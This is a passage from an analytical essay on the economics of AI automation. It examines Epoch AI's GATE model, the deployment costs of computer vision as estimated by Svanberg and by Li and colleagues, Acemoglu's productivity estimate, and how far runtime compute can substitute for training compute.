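where ρ is negative, so the tasks are complements. More of one task cannot fully make up for a shortage of another, however much of it there is. A company with a million AI invoice checkers and no one to negotiate with suppliers will not sell much more than before. The default is ρ = −0.65.

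World output then combines this labour with ordinary capital, K. With the default settings it is

Y = A × X^0.65 × K^0.35,

where A is a constant for general productivity. (Users can add a factor in fixed supply, such as land.)

Suppose people do every task at first, and AI then supplies unlimited digital workers for half of the tasks. If everyone moves to the other half and the capital stock stays the same, output rises to a little over three times its old level, and adding more digital workers to the automated half doesn't raise it further. Davidson guessed that the same change would raise output eightfold.

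A digital worker is therefore worth much more on a task where work is scarce than on one where it is plentiful. Up to a limit, this gives the planner a reason to automate hard tasks even when they take a lot of compute to run.

### When a task goes to AI

Epoch AI says that the planner uses AI on a task if the benefits exceed the costs, but it does not write this out as a rule. One can be derived from the model's equations using *shadow prices*. The shadow price of a scarce resource is the value of one more unit of it in its best available use. Let λ be the shadow price of compute, ω the shadow price of labour, and v(i) the value of doing a little more of task i.

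1. Another worker on task i adds v(i). If that were more than ω, the planner would move people to the task, so v(i) can never exceed ω.
2. Another unit of compute on the task adds 1/q(i) of a digital worker, which is worth v(i)/q(i). If the planner runs AI on the task at all, this must equal λ, because otherwise the compute would be worth more somewhere else. So v(i) = q(i) × λ.
3. Together these mean that AI works on a task only if q(i) × λ is no greater than ω.

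The task goes to AI, then, when

q(i) × λ < ω.

This is the break-even rule q × p < w with shadow prices in place of market prices. If q × p exceeds w, only people do the task, although AI could do it. The derivation assumes that people can move freely between tasks, as they can in GATE by default.

In the example of the 10³⁰ run and the $10 digital worker, if labour is worth $30 an hour, AI is worth using up to a penalty of 3. A task reaches that penalty when it needs √3 ≈ 1.7 times as much training as the largest run. People therefore still do every task that needs between 1.7 × 10³⁰ and 10³¹ FLOP, even though AI could do it. The multiplier extends capability by a factor of 10 but profitable automation by only 1.7. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation stops at the limit of capability or the limit of cost, whichever comes first.

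Training and running AI compete through λ, the shadow price of compute. When the planner does both, a unit of compute must be worth the same in either use. If a larger training run would unlock valuable tasks, the shadow price rises for every use of compute. At twice the price, the $10 worker costs $20, and AI is used only for tasks up to 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At more than three times the price, AI is not used even for tasks that carry no penalty. An unchanged invoice checker can therefore become too expensive to run because its chips are worth more in training.

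Under GATE's default settings, a task can be automatable without being worth automating. When the largest run reaches 10³⁴ FLOP, the multiplier extends it to 3 × 10³⁶ and every task counts as automatable. Suppose compute by then costs a thousandth of the 2025 hardware price and labour is still worth $30 an hour. Under the rule, AI takes about 91% of tasks and people keep the hardest 9%. A further tenfold fall in the price of compute, or a tenfold rise in the value of labour, would shift only four or five percentage points more to AI, because the minimum requirement and the penalty both climb steeply. Labour probably would become more valuable, because people would be doing the only tasks in short supply.

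Tasks assigned to AI can also get few digital workers. With ρ = −0.65, if one AI-run task has 100 times the runtime requirement of another, the planner gives it six times as much compute but only about a sixteenth as many digital workers.

The appendix leaves it uncertain how closely the simulations follow this rule. It describes people as spread evenly across the "non-automated" tasks, which agrees with the rule if those include tasks that AI could do, but at too high a cost. If they include only tasks that AI cannot do at all, the simulated planner has to assign a few digital workers to very expensive tasks when people would be cheaper, and the simulations would miss part of the gap between the tasks AI can do and the tasks it can do economically.

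### Paying the penalty or training a larger model

A larger training run removes the extra runtime compute from every use of the model, so the planner's choice depends on how much work there is to do. Raising the largest run from 10³⁰ to 10³¹ FLOP takes another 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP. For a task that needs a training run of 10³¹ FLOP, this cuts the compute needed to run a digital worker for a year from about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

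If the economy needs 1,000 such workers, the training takes nearly 300 years to save as much compute as it used, so it is better to accept the penalty. With 300,000 workers, it does so within a year. Longer running times therefore suit rare, valuable work, and more training suits mass office work.

More training also makes it possible to automate new tasks, which is worth more than any saving in compute if those tasks hold back the rest of the economy. But chips and software keep improving, initially by 27.5% and 70% a year, so compute saved in later years is worth less than compute spent now. The planner may therefore do best to accept the penalty for a while and train the larger model when compute is cheaper.

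Epoch AI reports that training falls to zero in the simulation after full automation, because its main value in the model is to make more tasks automatable. It says less about the split between training and running AI before then. However, according to the equation for q(i), training would still reduce the compute needed to run AI after full automation, until the largest training run itself reached 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions are probably poor near and after full automation, and that in reality training might remain useful for tasks beyond human ability.

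### Simulated growth and its critics

With the default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reacted with disbelief. Two of GATE's contributors, Potlogea and Ho (2025), call the number extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux* and ask readers to use the model for qualitative lessons.

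The GATE paper's main lesson is that growth can speed up well before full automation. In the default simulation, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. In a note, the paper defines full automation as AI being capable of every task, even if it does not yet perform them all, so the milestone is technical automatability. How much of the work AI actually does at that point depends on the runtime requirements and on λ.

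The simulated planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output and more than 100 times Epoch AI's $200 billion estimate of actual spending. Epoch AI links such unrealistic investment to the assumption that software alone can replace people on every task, when many tasks would also need robots or other equipment. Potlogea and Ho are less sure of the cause and suggest that actual investment may be too low. If the planner does invest too much, the compute shortage eases too early in GATE, and training and running AI would compete for compute for longer than in the simulations.

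Potlogea and Ho tested their conclusion by switching on three optional obstacles together: developers capture only part of the benefit of research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers cannot change tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it passed 30% near full automation. This is good evidence that the obstacles do not remove the acceleration. None of them makes AI more expensive to deploy, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of deployment costs.

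Potlogea and Ho report that sceptics criticise GATE for leaving out robotics, market power and the slow spread of technology, while some AI researchers think it is too conservative because it leaves out general technological progress outside AI and runaway improvement in software. Potlogea and Ho reply that no single model can contain every bottleneck, and that adding more of them to make the results less extreme risks fitting the model to a desired answer. This is a fair defence of a general growth model, but it is weaker for the question of which tasks go to AI, since the omitted costs would count directly against AI in the comparison with people.

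In its report on its 2025 work, Epoch AI still listed as further work calibrating GATE with real-world data and adjusting the model's equations and parameters to give realistic predictions.

### Costs and differences the model leaves out

The largest omission from GATE's cost condition is the cost of integration. In the model, a digital worker costs only its runtime compute, which in effect sets integration costs at zero for every task. If connecting, checking and correcting the AI costs h for each hour of work it replaces, the condition becomes q(i) × λ + h < ω. Cheaper chips, better software and larger training runs lower q(i) × λ, but not h in this formula.

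Replacing markets with a planner also favours automation. The planner uses compute wherever it is worth most and, unlike an AI company, never has to recover the cost of past training through its prices. It would therefore automate some tasks that are not worth automating at the higher price a company would charge. A company with market power might also hold back a capability or ration access. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE cannot represent such behaviour and that it does not produce wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones. The shadow prices are implicit in the planner's choices, so users cannot check them directly.

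Epoch AI assumes that the planner does every automated task with the most advanced model available. It says a smaller model might sometimes be cheaper for simple tasks, but expects the difference to be modest. In the equation for q(i), however, a simple task uses only its low minimum of compute even when a huge model does the work. In practice, a larger model of the same design uses more compute each time it runs. The assumption is harmless if small models remain available for easy work, as they usually do, but it leaves out the added cost to a firm that uses a frontier model for everything. The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, calls the assumptions about model costs controversial and asks for a clearer account of how running costs grow with model size. He also thinks that writing down definite equations is valuable because it gives people something to argue about.

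GATE gives tasks only one dimension of difficulty, so a task that takes more training to learn also takes more compute to run. Some real tasks may not fit this pattern, such as recognising a rare plant disease in a photograph, which could require a lot of training but then take only a fraction of a second. Watching hours of video for a simple event would take little training but a lot of compute to run.

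The value of labour also has one dimension, because people can move to any task and an hour of work therefore has the same shadow price everywhere. The model has no highly paid specialists whose work might be worth automating despite a 100-fold penalty. GATE's alternative setting gives each task its own price of labour, but only by preventing workers from ever changing tasks.

GATE also uses a single number for software progress. Epoch AI recognises that some improvements reduce the compute needed for existing abilities while others create new abilities, but the model does not distinguish between them. It therefore cannot represent Davidson's case of software that helps only with training, in which running AI on feasible tasks would require a lot of compute for longer.

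Finally, the simulation is coarse where the cost limit matters most. It divides the economy into 20 groups of tasks when it allocates digital workers. With the default settings, neighbouring groups that AI cannot perform without a penalty differ more than tenfold in runtime requirement, so the simulation switches about 5% of all tasks from people to AI at once.

### GATE and Davidson's model compared

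GATE takes its effective FLOP gap from Davidson, and the two models give the same result for the very end of the transition. The hardware needed to finish a training run of 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP in a year could afterwards run about three trillion of GATE's most demanding digital workers. Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP run gives the same number at his own runtime requirement.

GATE and Davidson differ on when a task counts as automatable. GATE counts every task as automatable once the largest training run reaches 10³⁴ FLOP, because the maximum multiplier makes up the rest of the training requirement. Each digital worker on the hardest task then needs 100,000 times as much compute to run, and hardware that could do the 10³⁴ FLOP run in a year could support only 100,000 of them. Davidson would not call that task readily automated, since his condition requires enough copies to replace everyone who does it. GATE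 has no such condition and lets the planner choose the number of digital workers.

An AI that is expensive to run can still meet Davidson's condition if there is enough hardware, because the condition ignores price. In GATE, running that AI competes for compute with training and with every other task. GATE is therefore better for studying which tasks are worth automating while compute is scarce. Davidson accounts for some integration cost by requiring that AI can "readily" perform a task, and GATE has no equivalent requirement.

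The disagreement about runtime compute may matter less for growth as a whole. Epoch AI reports that GATE's results depend most on the training needed for full automation, the effective FLOP gap and the returns to hardware and software research. It does not list the runtime parameters, although it had not yet published a full sensitivity analysis. This is consistent with Davidson's finding that runtime compute is rarely a bottleneck, at least in an economy where computation is the only cost of using AI.

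## The view that deployment cost leaves many feasible tasks with people

A trained AI model usually has to be customized for a particular job. A factory that wants AI to spot faulty parts has to collect pictures of its own parts, adjust the model until it makes few enough mistakes, connect it to the production line and pay engineers to maintain it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* calls this customization the last mile and argues that its cost will keep automation well behind technical progress. According to the article, 80% of tasks in computer vision (AI that interprets images) are technically feasible to automate, but AI would be cheaper than people for only 23% of the work, measured by wages.

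The article also argues that cost explains most limits on AI capability. AI performance improves predictably as developers add data and computation, so almost any level of performance should be available at some price. If nobody has built a system that does a task well enough, the data or computation probably costs too much. This argument is convincing for a task like recognising a cracked part, where the right answer is clear and examples are easy to collect, but less so for tasks where nobody can say afterwards which decisions were right, because developers can't get better examples by spending more.

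### Spreading a fixed cost over few or many workers

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, who each cost $48,000 a year. Checking that ingredients are fresh makes up about 6% of a baker's work. A camera and a trained vision system could do this, saving the bakery about $14,000 a year.

Svanberg and colleagues estimate the engineering cost of a system at $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over the five-year life they assume, with future costs discounted at 5% a year, this comes to $2.87 million. By the same method, five years of ingredient checks cost the bakery $65,000.

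A bigger bakery pays the same engineering cost but spreads it over more work. If a baker works 2,000 hours a year, at $24 an hour, and checks ingredients for 120 of them, the figures are:

| Bakers | Cost of checking by hand over five years | Engineering cost per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $65,000 | $1,050 |
| 50 | $650,000 | $105 |
| 220 | $2.9 million | $24 |
| 5,000 | $65 million | $1 |

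At about 220 bakers, the system costs as much as the labour it would replace. Svanberg and colleagues call this the *minimum viable scale*. Large firms adopt first because they have more labour cost to save, as do the high-wage countries in Zeira's model.

The break-even rule needs another term to include this cost. Write F for the fixed cost of a system and H for the hours of human work it replaces during its life. AI is cheaper when

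F/H + q × p < w.

In the bakery, the runtime cost q × p hardly matters. Svanberg and colleagues assume that a chip rents for $0.34 an hour and is busy 85% of the time, which comes to $0.40 per useful hour. The chip can classify about 50 million images in an hour, but they charge one chip-hour for every hour of human work, which they consider an upper limit. Free runtime compute would therefore save at most 40 cents per hour of checking. In GATE, by contrast, F is zero.

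### Testing 414 tasks

To find out how common the small bakery's situation is, Svanberg and colleagues started from O*NET, a US government database of about 19,000 tasks in 1,016 occupations. They searched it by hand for work that computer vision could take over, such as inspecting products or interpreting medical scans, and found 414 tasks in US businesses outside farming. They left out tasks that would need very complex additional machinery, such as driving, and tasks whose criteria change each time, such as judging the costumes for a new stage production.

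They then recruited people online who knew each occupation and asked them how often a worker could make mistakes and still count as qualified. They got an average of nine answers per task. For the 33 tasks where they found nobody suitable, they used the average accuracy for the other tasks, which was 92%.

The required accuracy determines how many labelled images the developer needs, and so the cost of data and training. In the formula Svanberg and colleagues use, the number of images is proportional to the error rate raised to the power −8.3, so halving the error rate takes over 300 times as many images. The evidence behind the formula stops at 95% accuracy, and about 40% of the tasks need more. Other researchers' formulas gave similar overall results, but Svanberg and colleagues warn that their estimates are sensitive to extrapolating beyond 95%.

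The full cost of a system is the sum of engineering, data, training, yearly retraining and running costs. Svanberg and colleagues compared this cost with the wages and benefits a firm pays for the task. They estimated those wages and benefits from national data on pay and firm sizes.

"Beyond AI Exposure" reports that 36% of jobs in US non-farm businesses include at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% include one that would be worth automating for the employer. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay in these businesses. The tasks worth automating account for about 0.4%, which before rounding is 23% of the pay for vision tasks. In a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of US firms, less than a tenth of the vision work is worth automating.

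The engineering cost comes from a single IBM project, which forecast demand and did not involve images. Six IBM engineers, each costing $40,000 a month, account for $1.44 million of the $1.765 million. Even so, cutting engineering costs by four fifths, or changing any other single cost assumption, raises the share from 23% to at most 33%. If the AI were worth twice as much as the worker it replaced, the share would be 30%.

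Each tenfold fall in cost makes only a limited additional share of work worth automating, because tasks differ so much in size. Some are so small that even a $1,000 system would not pay for itself, while others would justify spending more than $100 million.

Svanberg and colleagues also compared their measures with the risk of unemployment across occupations from 2010 to 2020. The measures explain 10.9% of the variation, slightly more than the 10.7% explained by the best earlier measure. This only weakly supports the cost estimates. Vision tasks account for such a small share of pay that automating them can hardly have caused much of the unemployment, so the correlation may reflect other features of the same jobs.

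### General models sold as a service

Many firms no longer need to build their own system. They can send images or documents to a general model that another company trained, and pay for each use. The developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers, and a customer's fixed cost may shrink to the time it takes to set up the service. If most automation happens this way, the 23% estimate is much too low.

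Svanberg and colleagues reply that their estimate already assumes a general model, and that the costs they count come from adapting it to a task. They expect such adaptation to remain necessary for two reasons:

- **Private data.** One manufacturer they studied wanted AI to recognise its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. A company that trains general models is unlikely to have pictures of every part that every firm makes.
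- **Slowing progress.** They expect general models to improve more slowly as training costs rise into the billions of dollars.

The argument about private data is stronger because general models have improved quickly since 2024. But even a firm with private data may not need to retrain a model. The manufacturer could try including pictures from its catalogue with each request, which would avoid the fixed cost of training but use more compute per photograph at runtime.

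Svanberg and colleagues also accept that language models transfer between contexts better than vision models do, and that firms often already have plenty of text. They still expect many firms to need customization, for example so that a model knows their products, but they leave it to future research to estimate what share of language tasks need no fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Their 23% figure is therefore poor evidence about office work that consists mainly of reading and writing.

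The "bare-bones" scenario comes closest to an off-the-shelf model. Data and computation are free, and a firm needs only two part-time engineers, who cost $165,000 for the initial work and $122,840 a year afterwards. In this scenario, the share worth automating rises from 23% to 49%. The small bakery still keeps its bakers on the task, because yearly maintenance alone would cost more than eight times what the bakery would save.

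Suppose instead that the bakery could buy the service for $5 per hour of checking. It would save $19 an hour, or $11,400 a year, and would switch if setting up and supervising the service cost less than that. General models can therefore overcome the last-mile problem for small firms only if they remove most of the engineering work as well as the training. Lower prices for language models would not be enough, because the $5 fee is already a smaller obstacle than the cost of setup and supervision.

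#### Wider sharing and falling costs

Sharing one system among many firms would make a much larger difference. If a single system did all the work on a task across the US economy, AI would be cheaper than people for vision tasks that account for 88% of the pay for such work. Sharing within an industry would achieve most of this increase.

Svanberg and colleagues doubt that firms will share systems this widely soon. A model that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, although both fall under one O*NET task. Firms may refuse to share the data a common system needs, and persuading many separate firms to buy it is expensive. In their simulation, significant automation occurs within a decade if the scale of each system grows by 20% a year, but takes decades if it grows by 5%.

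Alternatively, each firm could continue to build its own system while the cost falls. If the cost halves every year from 2022, it will fall to a sixteenth of its starting level by 2026, making AI cheaper than human workers for half of the vision work. The same fall would take until about 2034 at 20% a year and until about 2048 at 10%.

Svanberg and colleagues assume that computation gets 22% cheaper each year, but a 20% fall in the total cost is harder to achieve because most of the bakery's cost is engineers' pay. Brookings expects the part of the cost that falls most slowly to hold back adoption. AI that writes and maintains software could make engineering costs fall faster, but neither publication includes this in its scenarios.

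### Automating part of a task

*Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) assumes that a firm either replaces people on a task completely or doesn't use AI for it at all. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) lets the firm choose how accurate its AI should be, with people doing the rest of the work.

Let W be what the firm now pays people for the task, and δ the visual part of the work. At accuracy a, the AI saves a share r(a) of the visual work and costs K(a) to build and run. The firm's total cost is

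W × (1 − δ × r(a)) + K(a).

The firm chooses the accuracy at which this total is lowest, and adopts AI only if the total is below W. A more accurate system saves more labour, but each further improvement costs more than the one before. At some point the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves. If that happens before the AI is as accurate as a person, *partial automation* is cheapest.

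#### Measuring how much work the AI saves

Li and colleagues measure r with *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty about the right answer. Suppose a worker has to identify which of 16 equally common parts is in a photograph. The worker can identify the part with four yes-or-no questions that each halve the number of possibilities. If an AI narrows the choice to two parts, one question remains. The AI has removed three quarters of the uncertainty, so Li and colleagues assume that it saves three quarters of the worker's time.

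People make mistakes too, so the AI doesn't have to remove all uncertainty to replace them. The general formula is

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req),

with a maximum of 1. H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the AI has looked at the image, and H_req is what remains after a person has done the task to the usual standard.

This is a neat way to quantify partial automation, but the assumption about time is doubtful. It relies on experiments in which people took longer to react when they had more options. A radiologist who gets a shortlist of two diagnoses may still need to examine the whole scan. Li and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate.

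#### What accuracy costs

To estimate K, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image model in 80 versions, which differed in model size, number of training images and number of categories to tell apart. From 4,000 observations they estimated a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used in training:

H_AI = e^k × (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G).

D is the number of images, T is the number of training steps, and M is the number of parameters in the model. The other letters are constants that vary with the number of categories, and the exponent a is unrelated to the accuracy a. Each fraction shrinks more slowly as its resource grows, so doubling the images does little if the model is too small. The formula explains 96% of the variation in results that the team held back to test it.

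Li and colleagues use the formula to compare two set-ups. The smaller has 25,000 images, 200,000 steps and 250,000 parameters, and the larger has 100,000 images, a million steps and five million parameters.

| Categories | Visual work saved, smaller set-up | Visual work saved, larger set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 91% |
| 500 | 35% | 75% |

At the paper's default prices, and leaving out the small cost of running them, the smaller set-up costs about $3.8 million and the larger about $23 million over five years. For a task with two categories, the best choice depends on how much visual work there is:

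- With $1 million of visual work, neither set-up pays for itself.
- With $10 million, the smaller one saves $8 million in labour and is worth buying, while the larger one costs more than twice what it saves.
- With $1 billion, the extra 11 percentage points are worth over $100 million, so the larger one is better.

The price of training compute in this example may be too high. The paper lists a chip speed of 4 × 10¹² FLOP per hour, but Svanberg and colleagues, whom it cites, assume that many per second. This may be only a labelling mistake, but if the hourly figure was used to calculate the price, the price is 3,600 times too high, and the buyer with $10 million of work should also choose the larger set-up. Engineering costs alone would still rule out that set-up for the buyer with $1 million of work.

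#### From single firms to the whole economy

The task data came from a survey of 3,778 people. The paper calls them domain experts, meaning they said they were familiar with one of 263 occupations. Respondents estimated how often workers currently make mistakes on each task and how often someone would be wrong by guessing. Li and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4o to estimate the number of separate visual decisions in each task, the categories in each decision, and the share of the work that is visual. Five researchers checked its answers.

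The results depend almost entirely on how widely firms share a system:

| One system serves | Full automation | Partial automation | Total share of exposed pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| The whole US economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 99.6% |

Sharing systems within narrowly defined industries is enough for 96.7%. Without any sharing, more than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, and the 10.8% comes from a few very large ones. Even with one system for the whole economy, computer vision would take over tasks that account for less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

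Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the cheapest arrangement in the long run. Their figures support this only if firms continue to build separate systems. When firms share systems, nearly all the automation that occurs is full automation, because revenue from a large market can cover the cost of the last improvements in accuracy.

Complex tasks are an exception. When AI systems are shared within each industry, AI takes over about 24% of airport security screeners' working time, which is almost all of their visual work. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual tasks such as identifying species, but AI takes over less than half of that because greater accuracy would cost too much with over 250 species to tell apart.

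### Why 23% and 11% are not comparable

It would be a mistake to conclude from the two headline figures that computer vision became less competitive between 2024 and 2026. They answer different questions:

| | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that counts as exposed | Whole task | Only its visual part |
| Firm's choice | Replace people or keep them | Any degree of automation |
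| Required accuracy | Worst that a qualified worker may have | Typical of current workers |
| Cost of building a system | $1.77 million | $2.14 million |
| Share worth automating, one firm | 23% | 10.8% |
| Share worth automating, whole economy | 88% | 99.6% |

Counting only the visual part of a task reduces what a system can save, while its engineering cost stays the same. Requiring typical accuracy rather than the lowest acceptable accuracy makes the system more expensive. Both changes reduce the share worth automating. Partial automation raises it, since a firm can automate part of a task that would be too expensive to automate completely.

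The two teams also estimate the cost of data differently. Svanberg and colleagues use survey answers about how hard the images would be to collect and label. Li and colleagues calculate it from workers' wages, with eight people labelling each image. Neither paper separates the effects of these changes, so how much each contributed to the lower figure is unknown. Both teams agree that fixed costs rule out most automation by single firms and that sharing those costs across firms would remove most of the obstacle.

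### From the share of tasks to economic growth

Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise productivity over ten years. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, by which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by that part's share of output. The calculation has four inputs:

1. AI can affect 19.9% of tasks, according to an earlier study of language models.
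2. Of these, 23% are worth automating, a figure *contra acemoglu on ai* traces to Svanberg and colleagues. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, the average from early studies of call centres and writing.
4. Labour is 57% of the cost of the tasks, as *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) reports in reusing the method. The saving is therefore 15.4% of their total cost.

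Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives about 0.7% over the whole decade, close to the 0.71% in the abstract of an early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The later working paper gives a maximum of 0.66%. By contrast, GATE predicts growth of 23% in a single year under its default settings.

The second input makes the estimate less than a quarter of what it would otherwise be. With the other three unchanged, the alternatives in *Beyond AI Exposure* give:

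| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| 23% (each firm builds its own system) | 0.7% |
| 49% (bare-bones system) | 1.5% |
| 88% (one system for the whole economy) | 2.7% |
| 100% (cost never prevents automation) | 3.1% |

The 23% doesn't fit well with the other inputs. It describes vision systems that firms build for themselves, while the 19.9% describes tasks for language models, which firms usually buy as a service. The 27% comes from studies in which AI helped people work faster, so it doesn't measure how much a firm saves by replacing them.

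But correcting the second input alone cannot raise the estimate above 3.1%. *contra acemoglu on ai* objects more broadly that Acemoglu leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. For example, his calculation omits AI's effect on research, which Davidson's model includes. Acemoglu thinks even his figure may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Harder tasks often depend on context and have no objective measure of success for AI to learn from.

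Some later estimates omit a cost test. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, which is a test of capability. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a follow-up to a study of translation, covers consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a productivity gain of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%, for an overall gain of about 20% over ten years.

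That calculation omits the share of tasks worth automating and uses a productivity gain as a cost saving. A worker who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for the same output. Using 64% as the labour saving gives a result of about 7%, which would fall to 1.7% if only 23% of the tasks were worth automating.

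## How far runtime compute can replace training compute

Both GATE and Davidson's model let runtime compute replace a lot of training compute, which makes many tasks feasible early but expensive. If runtime compute can replace only a little training compute, fewer tasks will become feasible early, and fewer will be feasible but too expensive to automate.

### Ways to exchange training for running

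A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Running it takes about 2 × N FLOP for each token it reads or writes. Runtime compute therefore rises with both the size of the model and the number of tokens it writes.

*Repeated sampling* means running a model many times on the same question and keeping the best answer. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one right answer. A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Game-playing programs often use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies and runs the trained network on each position.

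Developers can also use more training compute to reduce the compute needed to run a model. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter, the rule behind DeepMind's model Chinchilla, gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. Training a smaller model on more data than this, called *overtraining*, can give the same quality. *Pruning* removes the parameters with the smallest values and retrains the rest. *Distillation* trains a small model on the outputs of a more capable one.

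Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how far several of these exchanges go before the rate becomes worse than 6 to 1. The figures below are the largest changes they found at constant performance:

| Technique | Tested on | Training compute | Runtime compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Language | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Pruning | Images | About 10 times more | About 10 times less |
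| Tree search | The board game Hex | Up to 40 times less | Up to 40 times more |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | Programming problems | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Programming problems | 1,000 times less | 1 million times more |

In Hex, the amount of runtime search needed to replace training depends on how well the program already plays. For a weak program, about 40 times more search replaces ten times more training. Near perfect play, the two no longer substitute for each other, because a larger network cannot reach perfection without search.

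The last row is the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson extended their curve over twice the range of their data, and similar results for mathematics problems levelled off. They could not measure chain of thought, because the experiments available in 2023 mostly compared using it with not using it.

At these rates, a digital worker that costs $10 an hour when fully trained would cost about $280 with a tenth of the training and expensive checking, and $10 million at the far end of the last row.

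Combining techniques works best when they operate in different ways. In Hex, overtraining and search together gave nearly the sum of their separate effects, but Villalobos and Atkinson expected most combinations to do worse. Their overall estimates depend on the type of task:

- Most language tasks need 10 to 100 times more runtime compute to replace a factor of ten in training, unless they require specific facts or skills such as rhyming.
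- Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, or that split into easier parts, need 100 to 1,000 times more to replace a factor of 100.
- Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts may allow a factor of 100,000 to a million, replacing a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

GATE's slope of m = 2 comes from this research and is at the high end of the range for ordinary language tasks, meaning that more runtime compute is needed to replace a given amount of training compute. Its default multiplier of 100,000 is more optimistic, because GATE allows it for every task, while Villalobos and Atkinson expected such a large factor only where checking is easy. Undoing overtraining accounts for a factor of ten, but the remaining factor of 10,000 is still more than they expected for step-by-step reasoning. With a multiplier of 1,000, the low end of Epoch AI's range, every task would become feasible at a training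 run of 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10³⁴.

### Measurements on reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models* to use long chains of thought. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared such models during a fellowship at MIRI, an AI safety research institute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* groups public test results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models wrote, then averages the ten best scores in each group.

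On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but these token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both differences fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

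The training figures are also approximate. Each group spans half an order of magnitude, so if the groups start at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, the training compute of two models from them could differ by a factor of 3 to 30. Because of this uncertainty alone, each order of magnitude of training compute could correspond to between 0.8 and 2.3 orders of magnitude of tokens.

A larger model uses more compute per token, so the ratio of tokens between two models differs from the ratio of compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters. Generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would then take only about 4.5 times as much compute.

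The correction is smaller for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. At that ratio, 14 times the tokens takes about ten times the runtime compute. These two corrections give values of m of about 0.7 and 1, so replacing training compute may take less runtime compute than it does in GATE. But the models came from different developers and years, and better algorithms may explain part of the difference.

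The two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger one scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as many points as the smaller one for each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one.

Ruiloba Portilla infers that runtime compute replaces training most effectively on harder tasks. The SciCode result suggests the opposite, since extra tokens barely helped the less-trained model catch up. On such tasks, longer reasoning seems to complement training more than replace it.

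Scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period the study covered, although that number has grown on most tests. The study used single runs, so it does not measure how much repeated sampling could add.

### The cheapest split between training and running

Suppose that performance depends on

T × i^(1/m),

where T is training compute and i is the runtime compute used for one task. As in GATE, m orders of magnitude of runtime compute replace one of training. If the developer expects U tasks, total runtime compute is R = U × i and the total bill is T + R.

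Now raise the runtime compute for each task by 1%. R grows by 1%, and the developer can cut training by about 1/m percent without changing performance. The bill is lowest when the extra running costs exactly what the training saves, so R = T/m, or

T = m × R.

At m = 1, the developer should split compute equally between training and running. At m = 2, two thirds should go to training.

More use makes each task cheaper. With m = 1 and invented starting figures:

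| | 1 billion tasks | 100 billion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Runtime compute per task | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Total runtime compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |

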